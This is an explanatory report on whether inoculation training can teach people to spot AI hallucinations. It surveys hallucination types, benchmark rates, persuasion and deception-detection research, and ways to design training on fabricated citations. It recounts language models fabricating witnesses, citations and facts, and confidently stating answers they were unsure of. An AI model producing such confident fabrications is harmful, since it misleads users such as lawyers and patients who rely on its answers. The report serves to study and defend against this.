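# Can inoculation train people to spot AI hallucinations?

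## What are hallucinations, and what is inoculation?

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that is false or unsupported by its source. Inoculation is a method for making people harder to mislead by showing them a weakened example of a misleading message, along with a refutation, before they meet the full version. Social psychologists developed it to counter human persuasion, and most of the evidence for it still concerns messages that people wrote. Whether it can also teach people to notice hallucinations is a newer question.

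Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, New Mexico, used ChatGPT in the murder appeal of a man serving life in prison. He gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming that he would get "a bulletproof summary". The output included witnesses who did not exist and police testimony that nobody had given, and he put it into his brief. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The apparent inventions included statements that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt. That detail looks plausible, so Aarons could have caught it only by checking the transcript.

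### Kinds of hallucination

Research definitions of hallucination differ in wording but share the idea that the output seems plausible. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) uses a definition that covers fluent, authoritative-looking content that is incorrect, fabricated or without evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to such errors, emphasizes whether the output is faithful to the source, policy or body of evidence it should reflect. Both definitions exclude obvious nonsense, which is also the kind of error people need the least training to spot.

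Invented sources are the best-known kind of hallucination. The model cites a court ruling, journal article or web page that does not exist. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 senior computer engineering students about their experiences, and nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources. The group was small and came from a single programme, so the share is only a rough guide to what other users see. Programmers encounter a similar error when a model uses a software function that no library contains. A single search will usually show whether a cited source exists.

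Some hallucinations are wrong facts given without a source, such as a false date, a made-up statistic or a rule that does not apply. One of the students described code for Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but failed when tested. Blanchard and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A tribunal held the airline responsible. To catch an error like this, users need prior knowledge or an independent source to check.

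When a user gives the model a text and asks for a summary or an answer based on it, the model may make claims that the text does not support. The New Mexico brief is one example. Another is a different student's report of asking for a summary of a scientific paper and receiving statistics and references that the paper did not contain. Some unsupported claims contradict the text, and others add to it. Additions are hard to classify because they can be true, and readers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Anyone who builds a detection test has to settle such cases beforehand, or the test may penalize participants for missing errors that are not there.

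Small errors in an otherwise true answer are probably the hardest to notice. A student asked for a scientist's biography and received a detailed account of dates, education and achievements, some of which were wrong or made up. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. A reader who checks two sentences of such a text and finds both correct may fairly reasonably stop there and miss the error.

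These kinds of hallucination overlap. A fabricated witness, for example, is both an invented source and a claim that the transcript does not support. The distinction still matters for training because each kind requires a different check, and learning to look up citations does not teach a person to compare a summary with its original.

### How common they are in late 2026

No single hallucination rate exists. The figure depends on the task, on how hard the questions are and on what the tester divides by.

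Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, currently measures hallucination on hard factual questions with *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

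That 4% is how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to give the right one. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong, and a model can lower it by admitting ignorance more often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. When it does not get the answer right, it evidently declines or answers only in part more than nine times in ten.

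Two correct figures for the same model's hallucination rate can be far apart, depending on which questions are counted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. This means it hallucinates on about 12% of all questions, and the remaining 9% or so are partial answers or refusals. The official definition counts only the 21% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so by that definition the rate is 12 out of 21, or somewhat more than half.

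This reflects a trade-off between answering and abstaining. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions without reference material, so it gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Which behaviour a user should prefer depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

OpenAI's figures for its GPT-6 Astra model need more caution. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The page's text suggests that the benchmark covers false claims the model makes about its own abilities, which are a small part of what people mean by hallucination. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the figures on the page had changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and had returned to the original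 numbers by the following evening. Two Stanford researchers she consulted, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed even the number of test items.

A separate test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they provoke hallucinations, and it warns against treating the results as error rates for ordinary use.

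Summarising is a different task, because the model is given all the information it needs. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise a given passage, has replaced its older test with a larger and harder one to keep up with stronger models. A model's hallucination rate on such a test cannot be used in place of its rate on questions it answers from memory, or vice versa.

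In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked publicly available models about US federal court cases and measured hallucination rates between 58% and 88%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites that result and acknowledges that models have improved enormously since, but it also points to hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

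The errors that remain rarely come with a warning, so a confident tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, many of them about things that do not exist or cannot be done. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged 29% of their hallucinations, meaning that they signalled a problem before going ahead anyway, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. The largest models' fabrications included details typical of real documentation, such as a version number or a quotation from a vendor's manual. Anthropic also found what it called a surprising number of cases in which its Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

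### What inoculation is

The name "inoculation" comes from vaccination. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless form of a pathogen so that the body can prepare defences against the real one. William McGuire, an American social psychologist, proposed in the early 1960s that people could build resistance to persuasion in a similar way.

Inoculation has two components, threat and refutational preemption. Threat is a person's recognition that they could be misled. According to the theory, this recognition motivates them to resist. Refutational preemption means supplying or practising the answer to a misleading message in advance, so that the person can use it to resist. A weakened dose provides both. It is an example of a misleading message with a label, an obvious flaw or a refutation that keeps it from misleading people, as a full-strength message without correction would.

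A lesson on hallucinations might begin with a trainer showing a law student an AI answer that cites a ruling to support a point about tenancy. The names of the parties sound right and the citation has the proper form. The trainer then reveals that the ruling does not exist, and that the volume and page number lead to an unrelated case. The student realises that she would have believed it, which is the threat. She also learns how to check a citation, which is the refutational preemption. A week later she reads an unlabelled answer about employment law, and the lesson has worked if she checks that answer's citation too.

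Learning only that this ruling was fake would barely help her, because the model will generate a different fake next time. This kind of training has to address a recurring pattern of error. Misinformation researchers call the equivalent approach technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise a misleading method whatever claim it is used to support.

In passive inoculation, the learner reads or watches the refutation, as the law student did. In active inoculation, she produces the refutation herself or practises, for instance by searching a set of AI answers for planted errors and then finding out which ones she missed. Many lessons would mix the two, with an explanation first and exercises afterwards.

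Several related measures are easy to confuse with inoculation. One is forewarning, which tells people that misleading content may follow but does not show or refute an example. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a forewarning. It may create some threat, but it does not show the user what a mistake looks like or how to find one. Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood the degree to which AI could hallucinate, and a justice at his hearing asked him in disbelief whether he ever watched the news. General warnings had been common for years, but they either did not reach him or did not help. Blanchard and colleagues find that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

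Debunking corrects a false claim after people have met it, whereas inoculation prepares them beforehand. Opposing lawyers who discover a fake citation and tell the judge are debunking it. A correction of one false answer can also serve as a weakened dose against later ones, if the reader takes the general point.

AI literacy teaching is much broader. It may cover how language models work, how to write instructions for them and when not to use them. Shoufan and Esmaeil make a case for including hallucinations in it. Many of their students wrongly believed that a model looks up answers in a database and makes something up when the search fails. Of the students' comments on how they spot hallucinations, 46% mentioned some form of verification, and the rest described an impression, such as that an answer seemed illogical or too general. Of the comments about verification, 30% involved going back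 to the same model, for example to ask how confident it was. A course that corrected these habits would be useful literacy teaching, but it would count as inoculation only if it included weakened examples of hallucinations and refuted them.

### The question to be answered

The question is whether people who have studied weakened hallucinations later reject more false answers than comparable people who have not, without also rejecting more true ones. The improvement must also hold on new topics and after a delay. Each of these conditions rules out a result that could be mistaken for success.

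Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (seeing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or discard it without having found anything wrong. A survey in which trained users say they now trust AI less would therefore not show whether they had become better at spotting hallucinations.

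The condition about true answers matters because most answers are true. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones on a set of 100 hard questions. If training only makes a user suspicious, so that she rejects half of all answers, true or false, she avoids about 6 false answers but loses about 40 correct ones. If researchers counted only the false answers, they would record a large benefit. They can use a measure called d-prime to assess how well people distinguish true answers from false ones, separately from their general tendency to reject answers.

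Training needs to carry over to new topics because nobody can prepare an example for every subject a model might get wrong. It also needs to last, since people seldom encounter a hallucination right after a lesson. As models improve and hallucinations become rarer, a user may have to remember for months a skill she has rarely used.

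## How does inoculation work against ordinary persuasion?

Research on ordinary persuasion provides only indirect evidence about hallucinations, but it shows how well inoculation works on the problem McGuire designed it for and which parts of his explanation have held up.

### The experiment on truisms

McGuire wanted to study beliefs that his students had never heard anyone attack, which he called cultural truisms. He compared a person with such a belief to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no defences. After much testing, he found truisms about health. Up to 75% of the students he tested gave the highest rating on a 15-point scale to statements such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal or that mental illness is not contagious.

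McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961, which Vinson (1978) describes in detail in *Resistance to Persuasion*. In the first session, students worked through defences of several truisms. A supportive defence gave reasons for the belief and mentioned no objections. A refutational defence presented weakened arguments against the belief and answered them. Some students read these defences, and others wrote their own. Two days later they read essays attacking the truisms and then rated their beliefs. After a refutational defence, the attack used the same counterarguments at full strength. Students in McGuire's experiments were usually told they were taking a test of analytical thinking, which hid the attempt to persuade them.

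| Treatment | Mean belief (15 = complete agreement) |
|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supportive arguments, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refuted counterarguments, then attack | 10.32 |

The last score is the average of the four refutation groups in Vinson's table, although his text gives 10.22. An unopposed attack lowered the truisms' scores by about six points. Supportive arguments reduced that drop by less than one point, which was not a significant difference, while refuted counterarguments reduced it by more than three and a half points, whichever figure is used.

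Supportive arguments did make students more confident at first. Before any attack, truisms for which students had read or written supportive arguments scored about 14.3, higher than those with a refutational defence. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. People's confidence straight after a lesson is therefore a poor guide to how well it has protected them.

Reading a refutation also worked better than writing one. After the attack, the refutation groups averaged about 11.3 if they had read their defence and about 9.3 if they had written it. A likely reason, given by Foster (1968) in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, is that about half the students who wrote without an outline came up with one defensive argument or none, and those who had an outline mostly reworded it. Active inoculation can evidently fail when learners lack the knowledge to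 produce a good refutation.

### How threat and refutation are thought to work

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, describes the messages from a companion experiment with 168 students. One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The refutational message called this belief obviously true but said that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. It mentioned the objections that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors, then refuted them in two detailed paragraphs. The attack attributed the same objections to modern research.

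Suppose a student has always taken annual check-ups for granted. She has never needed reasons for them, so a supportive message seems obvious and she pays it little attention. The two objections mildly shock her, because she realises that someone could argue against her belief and she might not know how to reply. This realisation is the threat, and it motivates her to read the refutation carefully. The refutation gives her two replies and makes the objections seem weaker. Over the following days she may look for more arguments herself. When the attack arrives, she has already heard its main points and knows what is wrong with them.

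The scores in this experiment were consistent with that account. Belief averaged 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack alone. It averaged 10.54 when students read a supportive message first, and 12.16 when they first read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack, so the refutation prevented nearly all of the drop in belief. However, students who read the refutation after the attack did just as well, at 12.31. McGuire had expected the order to matter but found no difference. All the messages came within one two-hour session, which may have been too short for a difference to appear. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) summarize later research on misinformation and likewise judge that inoculation and debunking are about equally effective overall.

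### What tests of the mechanism found

The best early evidence that threat matters comes from an experiment McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1962, in which they told some students in advance that an attack was coming. Vinson reports that the warning raised the average belief after the attack from 10.93 to 11.67, and that the whole benefit came from students with supportive defences. The theory predicts this result because supportive arguments lack a threat until a warning adds one, whereas a refutation already contains one. *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* (2022) accordingly treats an explicit forewarning as optional.

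Experiments on reassurance had more mixed results. In 1965, Anderson and McGuire found that reassuring people beforehand made supportive defences less effective but did not weaken refutations. In another experiment, more threat produced more resistance, as expected, but so did more reassurance. McGuire's explanation was that reassurance after a threat may encourage people who are already motivated. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result.

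There is also evidence that a refutation makes the attack less convincing. In an experiment with a week between defence and attack, students who had read a refutation of the attacking arguments rated the credibility of those arguments at 45.20 out of 70 on average, against 53.69 for students with no defence. McGuire found much weaker evidence that inoculated people develop arguments of their own. They listed somewhat more, but the difference was not significant. High-school teachers with no training in judging arguments rated the quality of these arguments at 3.19 out of 5, against 3.01 for the arguments of students with no defence.

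Foster questioned whether people are as unprepared as McGuire assumed. In a pilot study, she gave psychology students five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. They produced about as many against truisms as against more disputed statements, although she did not score their quality. The students' opinions also shifted towards the arguments they had written. A trainer who asks learners to argue for a false claim should therefore make sure they then refute it.

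Truisms can lose their near-universal acceptance. When Vinson tested the toothbrushing belief in 1978, only 20 of 80 ratings were at the top of the scale. He also describes an earlier experiment by Pryor and Steinfatt, in which supportive arguments protected such strongly held beliefs as well as refutations did. Pryor suggested, and Vinson agreed, that people had become familiar with both sides of these issues and so no longer needed a threat to make them take a defence seriously. McGuire had predicted something similar for openly controversial beliefs. Refutations may therefore have the largest advantage over supportive arguments when people feel no need to be on guard.

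### What a warning does without a refutation

In forewarning studies, people receive a threat but no refutation. William Benoit combined 12 such studies in 1998 and found that warned participants were less persuaded than unwarned ones, with an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, analysed a larger set of studies and found that the effect of a warning depended on when the researchers measured attitudes. Once people had received the persuasive message, those who had been warned resisted it. Between the warning and the message, people strengthened their own views on topics that involved them and had immediate consequences, but moved towards the position they expected to hear on less involving topics. Wood and Quinn attribute this move to worry about seeming gullible, since someone who already agrees cannot be persuaded.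 These shifts are probably shallow, since in earlier experiments people returned to their original views when the experimenters cancelled the message.

A warning can lead people to resist a message in at least two ways. They may think of objections and further reasons for their own view, or they may resent the attempt to influence them and reject the message to assert their freedom, which requires no thought about the topic. The second reaction would be a problem in training meant to improve judgement, because people would reject good arguments along with bad ones. The forewarning studies could not detect this problem, because every message opposed the participants' existing views and the researchers measured attitudes rather than the ability to tell sound claims from false ones.

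Wood and Quinn left out inoculation studies because these give people arguments about the issue as well as a warning. So Wood and Quinn's results do not show how much a refutation adds.

### How large the effect is

In a 2010 meta-analysis of the available inoculation experiments, John Banas and Stephen Rains found an average effect of d = 0.43 compared with no treatment. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individuals vary. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person resists an attack better than about 67% of untreated people, compared with 50% if inoculation had no effect. An effect of this size is useful when a short message can reach many people, but it leaves a lot of inoculated people easy to persuade.

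The advantage over supportive arguments was about half as large, at d = 0.22. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, note that only about half of the studies in the meta-analysis made this comparison. Without it, some of the apparent benefit of inoculation might come from spending time on the topic.

Benoit's correlation of 0.18 for warnings converts to a d of roughly 0.37, not far below the average for inoculation. The two reviews cover different experiments, so this small difference does not prove that refutation adds little. But it is a good reason to test inoculation against a plain warning as well as against no treatment.

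Banas and Rains also found that resistance did not increase significantly with the amount of threat. This is a problem for the theory, in which threat is central. Threat did matter in the early experiments, which manipulated it directly, so later researchers may have measured it poorly. It may also be that a small threat is enough and more of it makes no difference.

The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's own experiments, because he reported too few statistics. Fransen and colleagues partly filled this gap by repeating the 1961 experiment with 679 students from three Dutch universities. In a pilot test, none of the original truisms reached the required average belief of 13, so the researchers used an updated version of the penicillin statement, about antibiotics, and a new one about the importance of investing in education. Students read a supportive essay, a refutational essay or nothing,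 and the attack followed two to seven days later.

Belief fell by 2.22 points without any treatment, by 2.40 after the supportive essay and by 1.40 after inoculation. The main finding of 1961 held up, but the benefit was much smaller. After the attack, inoculated students scored 0.6 points higher than untreated students (11.51 versus 10.91), compared with more than 3.5 points higher in the original study. Inoculation clearly helped with education, where belief fell by 1.74 points, compared with 3.04 among untreated students. With antibiotics, the drops were 1.06 and 1.40 points, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the antibiotics essays, which were more than 60 years old, may have lost credibility.

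### From defending beliefs to recognising techniques

Classic inoculation protects one belief at a time, which suits a health campaign with a single message. But new false claims appear constantly, so some researchers turned to technique-based inoculation.

In 2017, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested this approach on climate misinformation. In one experiment, participants read about a petition in which thousands of supposed experts rejected human-caused global warming. Some had first read an explanation of how campaigners use fake experts to suggest that scientists disagree, which used the tobacco industry as its example and did not mention the petition. Among participants who had not read the explanation, the petition made supporters of free markets less accepting of human-caused warming and people with little support for free markets more accepting. The explanation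 neutralised this polarising effect, apparently because participants applied what they had learned about the tobacco industry to the climate petition.

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden made the learner more active with *Bad News*, an online game about misinformation on social media. Players act as fake-news producers and earn badges for six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. The weakened dose is the player's own humorous attempt at deception. In 2019, Roozenbeek and van der Linden reported that about 15,000 players rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game than before, but the study had no control group. A smaller randomised trial, in which the control group played Tetris, also found a benefit. Later reanalyses of such games cast doubt on whether players had become better judges or only more suspicious.

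A game takes time and reaches only people who choose to play it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues therefore tested short videos in 2022. Each explained one manipulation technique with a harmless example. The video on false dichotomies used a *Star Wars* scene in which a character insists that anyone who is not with him is his enemy. In six randomised experiments with about 6,500 participants in total, people who had watched a video were better at recognising its technique in social media posts than people who had watched an unrelated video. Some posts were neutral, so a viewer who called everything manipulative would not have scored well.

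The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they showed some viewers a single test question about a made-up headline and put the same question to a control group that had not seen the advertisement. More than 22,000 people answered. Those who had seen a video identified the technique correctly about 5 percentage points more often. The gain was small, but the viewers had not signed up for a lesson. A single question soon after the video provides little evidence of lasting skill.

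Fransen and colleagues argue that technique training lacks a crucial part of McGuire's method. Classic inoculation makes people think about reasons for a specific belief, which strengthens it. Technique training only helps them recognise manipulation, and people who know that a message is misleading may still absorb some of it. Research on corrections supports this concern, as Spearing and colleagues note that people often still rely on misinformation to some extent even after a clear and credible correction. For detecting errors, however, recognition is the outcome that matters most, and it does not require the learner to already hold a belief about the topic. This difference in outcome also means that d = 0.43 cannot simply be used as an estimate for technique training, since Banas and Rains mostly reviewed studies of how well people kept their attitudes under attack.

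### Inoculation by chatbot

A recent format again defends particular beliefs, but uses a language model as the trainer. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MindFort, a website with a chatbot called Forty. Forty first appears to oppose the user's belief and raises common misconceptions, then guides the user towards refuting them. The researchers hoped that a conversation could respond to what each user already thinks, which a fixed essay cannot do. Forty ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is far behind those available in late 2026.

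The analysis covered 61 people. Each took four short lessons, one each on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene, and protecting nature. In one lesson they talked with Forty, in another they read a supportive essay, and in a third they refuted four misconceptions in writing, using outside sources but not AI. The fourth had no treatment. Each lesson ended with a persuasive but misleading essay. Participants rated their certainty about a true statement before the treatment, after it, and after the misleading essay.

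Without treatment, the essay reduced certainty by an average of 2.18 points on a 15-point scale. The drop was 1.80 points after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the chatbot conversation. The direct comparison between the chatbot and no treatment was significant, but a test across all four conditions was not (p = 0.09), nor were the direct comparisons of the chatbot with reading and writing. When Szabó and colleagues adjusted for each person's loss of certainty without treatment, the chatbot did significantly better than both reading and writing in paired comparisons, but the overall test was again not significant. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and topics, no treatment had a significant benefit.

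The comparison also depends on the starting point. From before the treatment to after the misleading essay, certainty fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and 0.54 with the supportive essay, although the paired comparisons on this measure showed no significant differences. The misleading essay came immediately after the treatment, which left participants no time to develop further arguments. MindFort's design is therefore promising, but the evidence that it works better than reading is uncertain. The chatbot was the trainer, and the researchers did not test whether users could spot errors in its own answers.

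## Is a hallucination enough like a persuasive attack for inoculation to apply?

McGuire designed inoculation for messages written to change a belief. A hallucination isn't written for that purpose, and its reader may never have thought about the subject. The analogy is therefore only partial, although people are most likely to believe either kind of message when they feel no need to be on guard. Much of the evidence on how far the analogy holds comes from research on human lies, and most studies that use false AI output did not train anyone.

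### The case for the analogy

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) argues that people cannot learn to handle AI failures from facts alone and need to experience them. Komissarov teaches courses on working with AI and describes learners as passing through three phases. At first they are impressed and accept what the AI produces. Then a failure hurts them, such as an invented citation in their own work, and this serves as the threat. Finally they learn to decide, task by task, whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert. One student let an AI design an entire application, which then gave wrong results in a live demonstration without showing any error. The student found this humiliating and afterwards designed the structure without AI, using it only for individual functions.

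The paper, which Komissarov calls theory-building, proposes a framework and does not test detection in a controlled trial. The course that produced this anecdote had 57 students, no control group and no validated measure of trust before or after. Komissarov admits he may have noticed the cases that suited his theory. The framework also covers problems other than hallucination, such as flattery and AI advice on personal decisions.

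Some of the reasoning is also questionable. Komissarov likens telling students that hallucinations exist to McGuire's supportive defence, but this is closer to a forewarning, and forewarnings were on average not much less effective than inoculation. McGuire's students also resisted better after reading a refutation than after writing one, so his work does not show that the lesson has to be first-hand. And a public failure is hardly a weakened dose, because the student met the error at full strength and discovered it too late, which is what inoculation is supposed to prevent.

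*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) presents JudgeGPT, a platform where people judge how authentic a text is and whether a human or a machine wrote it. The paper proposes that repeated exposure to AI-generated content on the platform may itself work as inoculation. Without feedback on which texts were false, though, this exposure would not include any refutation.

### Intent, belief and appearance

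In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025) uses this case in *New sources of inaccuracy?* to argue that hallucinations differ from human misinformation, because Google did not intend to mislead and the system had no beliefs or goals. Shao adds that existing remedies, such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy, often rest on the assumption that the communicator has intentions.

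Hallucinations are not intended to deceive, which removes one possible motive for resisting them. Someone who learns how the tobacco industry used fake experts may resent the trick and watch for it elsewhere, but with a hallucination there is no deceiver to resent. People can still feel threatened without resentment, however, as they do when they learn that their car's brakes are faulty. Less resentment might even make learners less likely to reject true answers.

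The lack of a prior belief is a bigger difference. McGuire's students already agreed that everyone should have an annual check-up, so he could give them answers to specific objections. A person who asks a chatbot for the date of a court ruling usually has no view about it, and a trainer can't prepare a refutation of a false date that the model has not yet generated. Komissarov accepts this difference and says he aims to build a new ability, judging when to trust AI. That puts hallucination training closer to technique-based inoculation.

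But technique-based inoculation needs a technique that people can see. A viewer who has learned about false dichotomies can find one in the wording of a post. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. A false date has the same form as a true one, so a learner who studies a hundred false dates may be no better at spotting the next. This is a more serious objection than the lack of intent, and it follows from how models learn.

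### Why models produce false statements that look true

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They begin with pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, and knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. All three were in the requested day-and-month format, because a format is a pattern that a model can learn.

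Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The test set for the judging task is half valid statements and half errors. In simplified form, the result is:

rate of errors when writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors when judging

The full version subtracts two terms. One is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and the researchers argue that it is small after pretraining. If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, it can only guess whether a given date is right, so it misjudges about half of the test set. Twice one half is one, so nearly every birthday it writes in such cases will be wrong. Under a related bound for rare facts,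 if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Developers then refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a student guessing on a multiple-choice test. If wrong answers were subtracted, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. *Nature* published the work in 2026 under the title listed by Georgia Tech,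 *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

This account supports the analogy a little, because hallucinations are especially likely in arbitrary details that rarely occur in the training text. A reader can often recognise such a detail as one the model may have guessed, even though she cannot tell from the wording that it is false.

### Why readers seldom question an answer

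Readers also have to think of checking, and they often do not. According to *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014), people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger the possibility of deception does not even come to mind. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, considers this default sensible because most people are honest most of the time and nobody could check every statement they encounter in a day.

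Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that, across hundreds of experiments, people distinguished truths from lies with 54% accuracy on average, compared with 50% by chance. They believed more often than they doubted, even when the researchers had warned them about deceit. People probably do worse in everyday life, because being asked to judge a statement itself prompts suspicion. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of research assistants who pose as participants. The real participants almost never suspect them, so detection is close to zero.

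The theory concerns people who lie to other people, so applying it to hallucinations extends it. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes that a false statement made without intent to deceive is not a lie, but argues that theories of lie detection can still inform fact-checking. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies his theory directly to AI, starting from students who used hallucinated references. The extension seems reasonable because a chatbot behaves like a cooperative speaker, its answers are mostly right, and the user is busy with her own task.

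People can spot most hallucinations when a task tells them to check. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 participants checked AI descriptions of images and recognised between 86% and 91% of the hallucinations, depending on the type. Everyday use rarely includes such an instruction, so training has to give people some other cue to check. Making them more suspicious in general is a poor way to do this. Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

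### How a false claim enters a decision

*When Hallucinations Travel* gives direct evidence of what happens when nobody stops a false AI claim. In two preregistered studies, 295 and 242 participants reviewed standardised information about medication, received an AI reply and then chose a medicine. The replies varied in the severity of their hallucinations.

In the first study, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood a risk and how they weighed how quickly a medicine worked against how long it lasted. They also made participants more confused about where a claim came from, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism. An invented mechanism may be particularly useful to someone making a decision because it offers a reason as well as a fact.

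The second study recorded people talking. When the hallucinations were stronger, participants used more of the false content while explaining their decision, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. They also reasoned less well about sources when they later recalled the interaction. The effects on what they passed on to others and on their later reflections were more limited.

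These results support the analogy in one respect, since a false answer can change people's reasoning much as a persuasive message does, even when no one is trying to persuade them. They also suggest that the best time to intervene is before people start using the claim in their reasoning. Someone who has forgotten that a claim came from an AI cannot apply a warning about AI to it. But neither study tested training, so the advantage of preparing people beforehand is still an inference. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a related experiment in which a chatbot's slight misinformation gave users more false memories, although the researchers had planted the errors deliberately.

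### Three ways to weaken a fabricated citation

A fabricated citation shows what a weakened dose could look like. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a citation for a nonexistent article called "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments". The citation credits the article to John Smith and Jane Doe and gives a real engineering journal, with a volume, an issue and page numbers.

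A trainer could simply label the citation as false. Learners would see that a professional-looking reference can be made up, and this might create threat. But a learner who sees the label first can easily tell herself she would have noticed. That would be harder if the trainer asked her to judge the citation before revealing the answer. She also would not learn from the label how to check another citation.

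Exaggerating a fake citation makes the flaw obvious. The authors' names already look like placeholders, and the trainer could add a publication date in the future and page numbers that run backwards. Learners would see that a model can invent each part of a citation separately. But they might conclude that fake citations look silly. Another invented reference in the same analysis has four ordinary-looking authors, a technical title and a real conference, so the trainer should follow an exaggerated example with a realistic one.

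The third option is to refute the citation with a failed lookup. The learner opens the journal at the stated volume and pages and finds no such article. She then tries the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, but it is also fabricated. This teaches her a procedure she can use on any other citation, and of the three doses it comes closest to refutational preemption.

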